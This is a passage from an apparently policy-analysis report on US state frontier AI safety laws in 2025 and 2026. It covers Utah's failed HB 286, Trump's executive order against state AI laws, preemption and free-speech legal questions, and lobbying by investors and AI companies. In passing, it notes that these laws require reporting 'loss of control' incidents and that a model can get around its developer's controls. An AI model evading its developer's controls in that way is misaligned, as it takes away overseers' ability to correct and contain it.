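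Finegold's long wait and New Jersey's late start look more like the result of low priority. State legislators deal with thousands of bills, and few voters ask them about the theft of model weights. Every frontier law that passed had at least one sponsor who made the subject a personal cause: Wiener in California, Bores and Gounardes in New York, and Edly-Allen in Illinois, who had to file her bill twice. A state without such a sponsor could easily do nothing, whoever was president.

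The low priority is easier to defend because a state can **rely on California**. Developers offer the same models across the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three aligned laws a de facto national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of its AI market. Anyone in New Jersey can already read a safety framework that California required. A New Jersey law would also send incident reports to the state's own officials, but that is a small gain for months of legislative work.

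If legislators are relying on California, we should expect few new laws, and the ones that do pass should add something. The record fits this fairly well. Illinois added an audit, and the Massachusetts Senate then voted for tests that go beyond the audit. Connecticut is an exception because it copied part of the California model. We have no direct evidence that legislators in the inactive states reasoned this way, so we can only infer their reliance on California from what they did.

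Most of the inactive states probably did not act because frontier AI was a low priority and California's law made it easier to leave the issue alone. Federal pressure probably mattered more in Virginia. The partisan-turnover explanation is still consistent with this record, because it requires only that frontier policy could keep advancing where Trump's coalition did not govern, as it did in Illinois and the Massachusetts Senate. But three states are not enough to show that Democrats everywhere were eager to pass these laws and that only Trump's allies stood in the way.

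The small number of laws gives some support to the general-retreat explanation, but no Democratic-led state outside California had passed a frontier bill through its legislature before 2025, so there was little earlier legislation to retreat from. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, raised a different concern while the Illinois bill was pending, asking whether these modest laws would lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm. OpenAI is already arguing that Massachusetts legislators should match Illinois and go no further.

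## What happened to the same kind of bill in Republican-led states?

No Republican-led state had a full frontier law by December 2026, though Republicans tried to pass one in several states. Legislators in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee introduced bills modeled partly on California's SB 53. A Republican in Michigan, where the parties share power, introduced a stricter one. Utah's HB 286 is the best comparison because its duties closely match SB 53's and the White House opposed it in writing.

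### What Utah's bill required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, wrote HB 286. He had managed a Google team that helped companies adopt an early AI model, and he told AP that the job convinced him big technology companies put money first. He released the bill on January 19, 2026, the day before the legislative session began. Michael McKell, a member of the Republican leadership, sponsored it in the Senate.

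A Utah House committee approved a version of the Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) that used nearly the same size thresholds as SB 53 and also placed most duties on large developers. Each large developer would have had to publish and follow a "public safety plan" covering the same ten subjects as a California safety framework. The bill's incident-reporting deadlines matched California's, and its maximum penalties matched those in New York and Illinois. Like SB 53, it did not require outside audits or ban dangerous releases.

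Fiefia added a requirement that large developers have a child protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. He also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than California or New York does. Developers would have had to report the theft or accidental release of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and a loss of control if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Officials would therefore have learned of near misses earlier under the Republican bill than under the laws two Democratic governors had signed.

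The whistleblower section was also broader than California's, covering all employees of a frontier developer, including those who do not work on risk. Employees who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay, according to a summary by the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group.

### A unanimous committee

On January 27, a House committee recommended the bill by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) record that Fiefia presented the bill alongside the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, the nonprofit that later worked on the Illinois bill. Most of the others who spoke in favor came from parents' and child-safety groups, such as Utah Parents United. The Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, spoke against the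 bill, as did TechNet, a technology trade group.

Many supporters came to talk about children, so the vote is weaker evidence of Republican support for catastrophic-risk rules than it looks. A poll that month suggests the public liked the rest of the bill too. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of Utah voters supported every component of HB 286 and 61 percent opposed Trump's order against state AI laws. But the Secure AI Project and another advocacy group, Encode AI, paid for the poll.

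Opponents objected to HB 286 on its merits as well as on grounds of loyalty to Trump. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute told the Deseret News that AI companies already respond quickly to market forces, and that Fiefia's AI proposals could raise First Amendment problems by controlling what people can learn from a chatbot. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore worried that the bill would influence how companies build future models, whereas Utah had previously regulated only how people use existing ones. Fiefia answered that he was asking companies to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents, and would leave their algorithms alone.

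### Where and when the bill died

The bill reached the House floor nine days after the committee vote and went no further:

- **February 5:** The House began debating HB 286. Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. Circling puts a bill on hold, but members can bring it back later.
- **February 12:** The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo opposing the bill.
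- **March 3:** The House moved the bill from its floor calendar back to the Rules Committee.
- **March 6:** On the last day of the session, the House filed it with the bills that had not passed.

In its one-sentence memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House says it is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo contains no legal argument and no request for changes.

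Axios' *Scoop* reports that White House officials had also lobbied Fiefia in private, speaking to him several times in the previous two weeks and urging him not to move the bill forward. A source told Axios that one official had said he would not be happy whatever Fiefia did.

News reports disagree about which chamber stopped the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that it died in the Senate, but the legislature's action log, copied in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), shows that it never left the House. The log lists no Senate action and no vote by the full House. The confusion is understandable because the memo went to Cullimore, a senator, and the Senate rejected another of Fiefia's AI bills that week, HB 438, which dealt with companion chatbots.

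UPR puts the memo a few days before Snider's motion, but according to the log, it came a week after. The memo therefore can't explain why the House first put the bill on hold.

The private talks might explain it. Axios published its report between February 12, the date of the memo, and February 26, when *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) cited it. Counting back two weeks suggests that the talks started between January 29 and February 12. If they started before February 5, House leaders may already have known that the White House objected. Snider's reasons are not in the log.

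### How Utah's leaders responded

House Speaker Mike Schultz said in February that he understood the administration's concerns about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security," as Cabrera reports. He promised the House would keep studying the bill. McKell, the Senate sponsor, also said the White House had raised national security, but he did not explain the concern when a reporter asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

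Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies doubted that security was the real motive. He pointed out that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China, which he considered a far greater risk than Fiefia's bill. Toscano has a point about consistency, though someone could believe that both chip sales and light regulation help American companies win.

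Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, objected to the federal interference. At a Politico event in Washington that February, he said that AI "regulation should be left to the states." But he called it "one thing" for a company to develop a model in competition with China, and promised to get involved once companies sold "sexualized chatbots" to children in Utah. That distinction helps the White House more than it helps HB 286, and it supports the bill's child protection plan much better than its rules on catastrophic risk.

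### The Republican letter and Fiefia's primary

On March 3, the day the House sent HB 286 back to the Rules Committee, more than 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump. They came from 22 states, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they praised his AI Action Plan but said they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing lawmakers "in Utah and other states" to abandon AI bills.

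In their letter, the legislators defended bills about "risks at leading AI labs" as well as protections for young people, so the letter is better evidence that some Republicans wanted frontier rules than the committee vote is. It doesn't show how many did. There are thousands of Republican state legislators, and MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors regulation, organized the letter.

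Fiefia then ran for the state Senate against the Republican incumbent, Daniel McCay, who was glad that HB 286 had failed. McCay told AP that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business." Fiefia made AI regulation a centerpiece of his campaign and told Republican activists that he agreed with Trump on taxes but not on AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that he won the June 23 primary with 69.5 percent of the vote to McCay's 30.5.

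The result is good evidence that a Republican in Utah could defy the White House on AI without losing Republican voters, but weaker evidence that they chose him because of AI. AP reported that people at one campaign event also wanted to talk about water shortages and immigration, and a primary in one district can depend on what voters think of the incumbent.

### Bills in six other states

Most of the other bills that ran into trouble in Republican-led states were not about frontier models, although reporters often group the Utah bill with them.

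| Bill | Frontier bill? | How far it got | Evidence of federal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Yes | House floor, no vote | White House memo and private talks |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Yes | Did not become law | No public memo known |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Yes | Did not become law | No public memo known |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Yes | Pending | No public memo known |
| Florida, DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights | No | Passed the Senate; House speaker refused to take it up | Reports of White House efforts; speaker agreed with the White House |
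| Missouri, Nicola's bill | No | Stalled in Senate debate | Republican senators cited Trump's order |
| Louisiana | Unclear | Stalled | AP attributes it to the administration's resistance |

*Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, classes the Nebraska and Tennessee bills as frontier legislation. Both bills, like Utah's, included a child protection plan. Republican-led states seem to have had their own version of the frontier bill, which combined California's rules on catastrophic risk with protections for children. Child safety was a sensible subject to add because Trump's order exempted it from the federal campaign against state AI laws. The exemption didn't help in Utah, where the White House opposed the whole bill.

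Without evidence of pressure, we can't assume that the coalition stopped the Nebraska and Tennessee bills. Most Democratic-led states didn't pass a frontier law either, probably because the subject was a low priority, and the same could easily be true in these two states.

**Michigan.** Botero and Zweifel-Keegan find that HB 4668 is closer to the original RAISE Act than to the weaker version New York ended up with, and would also require an outside audit. This makes it one of the strictest frontier bills in the country, and its sponsor is a Republican. The parties share power in Michigan, so the bill's slow progress is weak evidence about either one.

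Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted parental controls on children's use of AI and a ban on AI systems that use a person's likeness without permission. The state Senate passed his bill by a large margin. House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to the floor and told reporters he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. DeSantis later put AI on the agenda of a special session.

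*50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead* (Rocco), a press release from the group that organized the March letter, lists Florida among the states where the White House moved against AI bills. White House pressure may have been unnecessary there, since Perez already agreed with the administration. Florida fits the partisan-turnover explanation, but only loosely, because its bill was not a frontier AI bill.

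**Missouri and Louisiana.** Missouri is the clearest example of how Trump's order could work without a memo. Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, proposed denying AI systems legal personhood and banning harmful deepfakes. He told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that two fellow Republicans held up the debate by raising the order. They worried about what the federal government might withhold from Missouri, and the order does threaten some states' broadband money. AP also attributes the failure of AI legislation in Louisiana to the administration's resistance but does not name a bill.

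Of the seven bills, only Utah's both addressed frontier AI and faced well-documented federal pressure. The argument about how the coalition affected frontier policy in Republican-led states therefore depends heavily on that bill.

### Did the White House kill HB 286?

Many people in Utah thought the memo killed HB 286. Melissa McKay, a child-safety advocate who had testified for the bill, told Axios that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it." She wanted the bill to pass and had reason to blame an outsider, but some evidence supports her. The legislature had about three weeks left when the memo arrived, and the House could have taken the bill off hold at any time during them. Its speaker cited the administration's concerns in explaining why it had not.

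Utah's leaders also had existing AI laws to protect. In January, Senate President Stuart Adams told Deseret News (2026) that the White House had "backed away" from challenging them after long discussions. A legislator who believed that Utah had reached an understanding with Washington would have been reluctant to risk it for a new bill that the White House had called unfixable.

Yet HB 286 was in some trouble before the White House wrote its memo. Cullimore had said in January that the bill needed work, the technology industry opposed it, and the House had put it on hold a week before the memo.

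The defeat of HB 438 is another reason for doubt. Fiefia's companion chatbot bill should have been much easier to pass than HB 286. It was meant to protect children, legislative leaders supported it, and Cullimore was its Senate sponsor. The House approved it by 68 votes to 1, but PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that the Senate rejected it on March 5, by 15 votes to 12. Cullimore said that legislators had been unable to resolve some last-minute concerns from the industry (McKellar, Cabrera and colleagues, *2026 Utah Legislature ends with feelings of one long 'Groundhog Day'*, 2026). Senators who rejected that bill might well have rejected HB 286 too, even with no word from Washington.

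McKellar and colleagues report that Utah legislators passed 541 of the 1,015 bills they filed in 2026, or 53 percent, so the more general argument that most bills fail doesn't apply there. The odds were probably better than that for a bill with a unanimous committee recommendation and worse for one that a national trade group opposed.

Cullimore's early doubts weren't fully independent of the White House either. In the January article that KSL republished, he told the Deseret News that HB 286 could "conflict with the intent of the executive order," which Trump had signed the month before. The coalition's influence on the bill may have begun before anyone called Fiefia. Cullimore may also have just preferred light regulation and used the order as a convenient argument.

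The White House probably ended any chance HB 286 had of passing in 2026, but it is unclear how good that chance was. The House might have passed the bill, given the vote on HB 438, but the Senate was much less likely to. Neither chamber held a floor vote on HB 286, so nobody knows how many Republican legislators would have supported frontier rules, with or without White House opposition.

### Utah compared with Illinois

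Less than three months after Utah's session ended, the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, and no House Republican voted against it. The obvious difference between the states is party control. It could have mattered because, although Trump's order applied to both states, Republican leaders in Utah had more to lose from a quarrel with a Republican president than Democratic leaders in Illinois did. The coalition could thus stop a bill in a friendly state with one sentence, without a lawsuit.

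Besides party control, Utah and Illinois differed in timing and in industry's response to their bills. Utah's legislature adjourned on March 6, a month before Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, while Illinois legislators did their main work on the bill after the restriction. The events explanation would therefore also predict that Illinois was more likely to act. So would the industry-pressure explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, while TechNet opposed Utah's.

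The 2027 session could help separate these explanations. Fiefia will be in the Senate, and after HB 286 failed he promised to refine his approach with the industry, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Utah will still have a Republican governor and legislature, but legislators will have seen a year of serious AI incidents. If they pass a frontier bill while the White House still opposes it, the incidents will have mattered more than party loyalty. If the White House drops its objection first, a new law would suggest that federal opposition was the main obstacle.

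## What did the White House do against state laws, and what did it achieve?

By December 2026, the White House had not overturned any state frontier law. It had repeatedly asked Congress to block state AI regulation, threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, and told two federal agencies to look for grounds for preempting state laws. It could claim some credit for the end of Colorado's AI discrimination act and for the failure of Utah's frontier bill.

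### The moratorium and the defense bill

The campaign began in Congress, which can override state laws nationwide. In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to insert a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill, according to a 2026 commentary by Andy Jung for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group. Reconciliation bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not have blocked the moratorium with a filibuster. California had not yet passed SB 53, and New York Governor Hochul had not yet signed RAISE. If the moratorium had become law, it would probably have prevented both states from enforcing their frontier laws until 2035.

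The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls it poorly conceived and "likely unconstitutional." The most obvious objection comes from *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states legalizing sports betting because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Supporters of a moratorium could answer that Congress has long barred states from regulating airline fares, which the court treats as a right that federal law gives to airlines. A moratorium written as a similar right for AI companies might survive.

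Trump returned to the subject in November 2025, declaring that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. Supporters tried to add the moratorium to the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Moriarty says this attempt was even less successful than the first. After failing to get what he wanted from a Congress his own party controlled, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

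### The administration's reasons

In the order, the White House argued that fifty states could create fifty sets of rules, and that start-ups would find it hardest to comply. Keith reports that in December 2026 Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. He also feared that states would define AI products differently, and that some services would leave states where compliance became too difficult.

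Conflicting state rules burden companies that make chatbots or hiring software, but they are a smaller problem for frontier developers because the three frontier laws are similar and apply mainly to very large companies. The White House's argument would be stronger if other states adopted the outside tests in the Massachusetts bill and each required a different method, because testing a model several times costs far more than filing nearly the same document in several states.

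A better argument for federal control is that a developer generally trains one model and offers it everywhere, so legislators in Sacramento can influence a product used by people who can't vote for them. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, accepts part of this argument. Keith reports that Fiefia would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But the argument supports passing a federal frontier law much more strongly than it supports stopping states from acting while there is no federal law.

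The White House also described a race for AI "supremacy" with foreign adversaries, by which its supporters usually mean China. If state rules delayed American models by many months, a Chinese developer could catch up. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, because a dispute over safety could have stopped a release under that bill. SB 53 does not require permission to release a model, and a company that already writes a safety framework should lose little time by publishing it. But the federal government has intelligence about foreign threats that a state emergency office lacks, which is a good reason for it to run the most sensitive tests itself.

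Trump's remaining complaint was that states were making companies build ideological bias into their models. The only state law he named was Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination. That complaint does not obviously apply to rules about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

### What the December order set in motion

Trump's order told federal officials to look for ways to challenge or discourage state AI laws. Mondaq's *March 2026*, a legal guide to the order's deadlines, points out that the order did not invalidate any state law.

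| Part of the order | Legal basis | Target | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Justice Department's power to sue in federal court | Any state AI law that conflicts with federal AI policy | Joined one known case, in Colorado; now part of a larger task force |
| Commerce evaluation | Commerce's advisory role on communications policy | "Onerous" state AI laws | No sign of publication |
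| Broadband condition | The law that created BEAD | States with laws on the Commerce list | No sign of a final condition |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding | The FCC's powers, which are disputed here | State reporting and disclosure laws | Deadline depends on the Commerce evaluation |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | State laws that alter "truthful outputs" | Proposed in July; still a proposal in late November |
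| Recommendation to Congress | Congress's power to preempt state law | State AI laws in general, with exceptions | Published in March; no statute |

Most of the pressure on frontier laws depended on a Commerce Department evaluation of state laws. The order gave Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish it and name the laws it considered onerous. Commerce had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. Frontier laws could fall into the second group because they consist mostly of disclosure and reporting duties. Mondaq listed SB 53 and RAISE among the possible targets.

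Commerce probably still had not published the evaluation at the start of December, although officials may have an unpublished draft. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on April 24 that Commerce had neither completed nor publicly announced it, and Jung wrote for WLF on June 22 that it was still missing. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's preemption efforts covers the order, the White House's proposal to Congress and the FTC's draft statement, but no Commerce list. The technology news site The Next Web reported that Commerce published the evaluation in March, but this is almost certainly wrong.

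Without that evaluation, other parts of the order could not work as designed. The FCC was supposed to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard within 90 days after Commerce published the evaluation. Commerce did not publish it, so the 90 days never began. The standard would have preempted conflicting state rules, which made it the part of the order most dangerous to SB 53 and RAISE.

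States on the Commerce list were to lose access to part of BEAD, the $42.5 billion broadband program. That part was the non-deployment money, which remains after states have paid to build their networks, and Mondaq put it at about $21 billion. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching a similar condition to their other discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting AI law could keep such a grant by signing an agreement not to enforce the law while the money lasted. A governor might thus have suspended a frontier law without a repeal vote or a court ruling against it.

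The condition faces a legal difficulty because Congress created BEAD and set its terms. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) that the executive branch has limited power to change the conditions on such grants by itself. The Supreme Court also requires Congress to state grant conditions clearly, so that states know what they are accepting. When Congress created the program in 2021, a state would have had no reason to expect that it might lose broadband construction money over AI safety reports. The White House seems to have expected this objection, because the order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

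The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on time. Its one known court case is xAI's suit against Colorado. Jung counts the case as a victory because Colorado agreed to pause enforcement of its AI act on the day the department joined, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado replaced the act before any ruling, which is consistent with the court's order if that order only put the agreed pause into effect and did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

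The federal government does not seem to have sued over SB 53 or RAISE by December 2026. There is no known federal suit against Illinois's SB 315 either, though that is less certain, and most of that law is not yet in force. The missing Commerce evaluation does not fully explain this restraint, because the order let the task force challenge laws that Commerce had not identified, and the Justice Department did so in Colorado.

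In an October 13 memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche replaced the task force with a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* finds that the memorandum concentrates on the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. The new task force also coordinates the department's own civil suits, so it could still sue a state. But it has many other duties, whereas the earlier group's sole responsibility was to challenge state AI laws.

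### The March framework and its exceptions

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendation to Congress that Trump had ordered. The White House proposed a national framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump AI Framework Would Deliver 'Big Tech's Top Policy Priority'*. States would also be unable to penalize a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. If Congress enacted the first rule, it would probably end the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, because those laws regulate how developers assess, secure and release their models.

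Critics objected more to how little the White House offered in return than to the idea of a national standard. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Common Dreams that the framework would preempt state laws while imposing "no additional standards of consequence." For frontier AI, that would remove an existing duty to report incidents without replacing it.

Trump's December order limited what his advisers could ask Congress to preempt. It excluded state laws on child safety, data centers and other computing infrastructure, and the state's own purchase and use of AI, though general reforms of construction permits could still affect data centers. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, so they do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State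 AI Laws* (2025) overstates their scope by describing child safety as exempt from the federal preemption efforts. State legislators may have treated these subjects as safe, but they had only the administration's stated intentions to rely on, with no legal guarantee.

Jung saw the framework as a change of strategy. A lawsuit can challenge only one state law at a time and can take years, whereas a statute could displace dozens of laws at once. The framework revived the subject in Congress, where Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March that would preempt conflicting state laws. A separate bipartisan package from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have replaced the three frontier laws with federal rules. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the package's bills had reached the House floor.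 As of November 29, Congress had not passed a preemption statute.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, missed its March deadline by almost four months. On July 1, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Federal law bans companies from deceiving consumers. The argument is that AI companies present their systems as accurate, so consumers reasonably expect that nobody has deliberately distorted the answers. A state that makes a company distort them, for example to reduce differences between racial groups, would therefore be requiring the company to deceive its customers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the conclusion that such a law "obviously conflicts"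 with the federal ban. Lawyers call this implied preemption, because Congress never said that it meant to displace the state law.

The weakest step is the claim that companies would have to deceive anyone. Moriarty notes that the FTC's legal analysis covers what companies tell consumers about their models, and that a company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing how it had adjusted the answers. That would let it obey both the state and federal laws, removing the conflict. He also doubts that merely offering a chatbot amounts to a promise that it is free of ideology. In an earlier case involving the manufacturer International Harvester, the FTC refused to treat pure silence as deception because that theory would have had almost no limit.

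The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports. A final policy statement would explain how the commissioners read the law, but it would not bind a judge.

In its announcement, the FTC used Colorado's AI Act as its example of a preempted law, although Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks earlier. By late November, the statement was still a proposal. Moriarty thinks it may even encourage regulation, because the FTC could use the same reasoning against an AI company that falsely implied its users' data was secure.

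None of this threatens the frontier laws directly, because they do not require developers to change a model's answers. SB 53 also penalizes false statements, which is in line with the federal ban on deception.

### Could a court strike down a frontier law?

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Constitution gives priority over state law only to itself, federal laws and treaties. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to make Texas obey a memorandum from President George W. Bush, even though he issued it to carry out an international court's judgment. Trump's order can direct federal employees, but state officials have no duty to follow it. To block SB 53 in court, opponents would need to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal law.

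The constitutional doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause limits the burdens states can place on interstate trade. A court would first ask whether SB 53 favors California companies over out-of-state ones. It plainly doesn't, because the same duties apply to every developer and many of the largest have their headquarters in California. The court could then weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefit, and strike it down if the burden was clearly excessive.

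*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it difficult for opponents to argue that California is in effect regulating models built and used elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs and some would have to rebuild their barns to comply. The Court refused to strike down the law just because it had practical effects outside the state. By the same reasoning, California can probably require an out-of-state developer to publish a safety framework. A state law that required changes to the model itself would be harder to defend.

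**Free speech.** The First Amendment argument is more serious. The government generally needs a strong justification to make someone speak, though courts let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

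SB 53 requires some disclosures that are clearly factual, such as a model's release date or the date of an incident. A safety framework also contains opinions, since a developer has to decide when a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. The state can argue that it lets companies form their own opinions, and that the risk of a model helping to make a biological weapon is a matter of product safety. A court could uphold or strike down the framework requirement. The incident reporting requirement seems more likely to survive a challenge, because the reports are mostly factual and developers send them to an official without publishing them.

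Companies might also argue that an AI model is itself a form of speech. In comments to the FTC, the ACLU (2026) said that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models but not others. On that view, a company can't defeat every safety rule just because its model produces text.

Implied preemption requires a federal law that the state law contradicts or obstructs, and Congress has not passed one on frontier AI. An FCC standard might have served in place of such a law, but Venzke questions whether the FCC has any authority over AI models. In a similar dispute, *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not impose a general ban on state net neutrality rules after giving up its own authority to regulate the same services.

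The most useful precedent for the administration may be *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had made insurers disclose policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. The White House hinted at this argument in its March framework, which justifies preemption partly by AI's foreign policy implications. But in *Garamendi* the president had already made agreements with foreign governments on Holocaust-era insurance claims, which are much more specific than a general wish to stay ahead of China.

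The Justice Department would also have a better chance in court if a company sued too. Jung notes that the department relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case and would face greater difficulties in suing alone. The free speech argument in particular rests on the developers' own rights, and fewer large companies are likely to make that argument because Anthropic and OpenAI have each backed at least one of these laws.

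### What the campaign achieved

The Colorado AI Act is the only enacted state law that the federal campaign clearly helped to remove, and it was already losing support. California and New York kept their frontier laws, and Illinois added one after Trump signed his order. California officials also sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Even if that suit rests entirely on older laws, it is the kind of state control over AI development that the White House wanted to end.

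States also remained active on AI more generally. ABC News reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, and National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) found that legislative activity sped up between May and August. Schruers's trade group, CCIA (2026), which wants a single national standard, said state AI regulation was expanding that year. These accounts describe activity, however, and by Brennen's count fewer states had enacted AI laws by July 2026 than a year earlier. Trump may have discouraged some legislatures even as others became busier.

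The campaign had more effect on pending bills than on enacted laws. A governor who has signed a law has already accepted the political risk, and the Justice Department must win in court to overturn the law. A legislator can easily drop an unfinished bill. Roll Call observed in February that lawmakers aligned with the administration were more likely to take its threats seriously, as Republicans in Utah and Missouri did. Virginia's Democrats are the main exception.

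Federal pressure seems to have had little effect on the frontier laws that Democratic-led states had already passed, since no court suspended one and no legislature repealed one to satisfy Washington. The effect on bills is harder to measure, because if a legislator in New Jersey or Virginia decided in January 2026 that a frontier bill was not worth a fight over broadband money, there may be no memo or vote to show it.

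## Did investors and AI companies oppose the laws along party lines?

AI companies disagreed with one another more than they split along party lines. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed Illinois's SB 315 two years later, although Democrats wrote both bills. The investors who wanted to override state laws spent on candidates from both parties. But more of the money helped Republicans, and the investors had allies in Trump's White House, so it is hard to separate the effect of industry pressure from that of the 2024 election.

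### What the investors argued

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that lobbied against SB 1047, thought governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, accepted that SB 53 made some allowances for start-ups but warned that rules on development could squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies.

The distinction between use and development makes sense for many AI products. A hospital and a toy company can build on the same model, and its developer can't foresee everything they will do with it. But the distinction works badly for the risks that the frontier laws address. A thief can steal model weights, or a model can get around its developer's controls, before the company has any customers.

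The start-up argument was stronger against SB 1047 than against SB 53. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies release for anyone to download, and a developer facing lawsuits under SB 1047 might have stopped releasing them. SB 53 creates no such liability, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But venture investors hope their start-ups will grow that large, and some already own part of a company that has. Newsday (2026) describes the main political group opposing these laws as funded by investors in OpenAI.

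### The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that a company gets the government to write rules that serve it. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

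Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal in which he aligned himself with Vice President Vance. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, took Anthropic's side. His support probably didn't help Anthropic's effort to avoid a partisan fight.

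Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's role. Scott Wiener outlined his first frontier bill in 2023, and Anthropic gave that bill only tentative support, after he had weakened it. Sacks's claim about start-ups is also weak, because SB 53 places its heaviest duties on Anthropic and companies of similar size.

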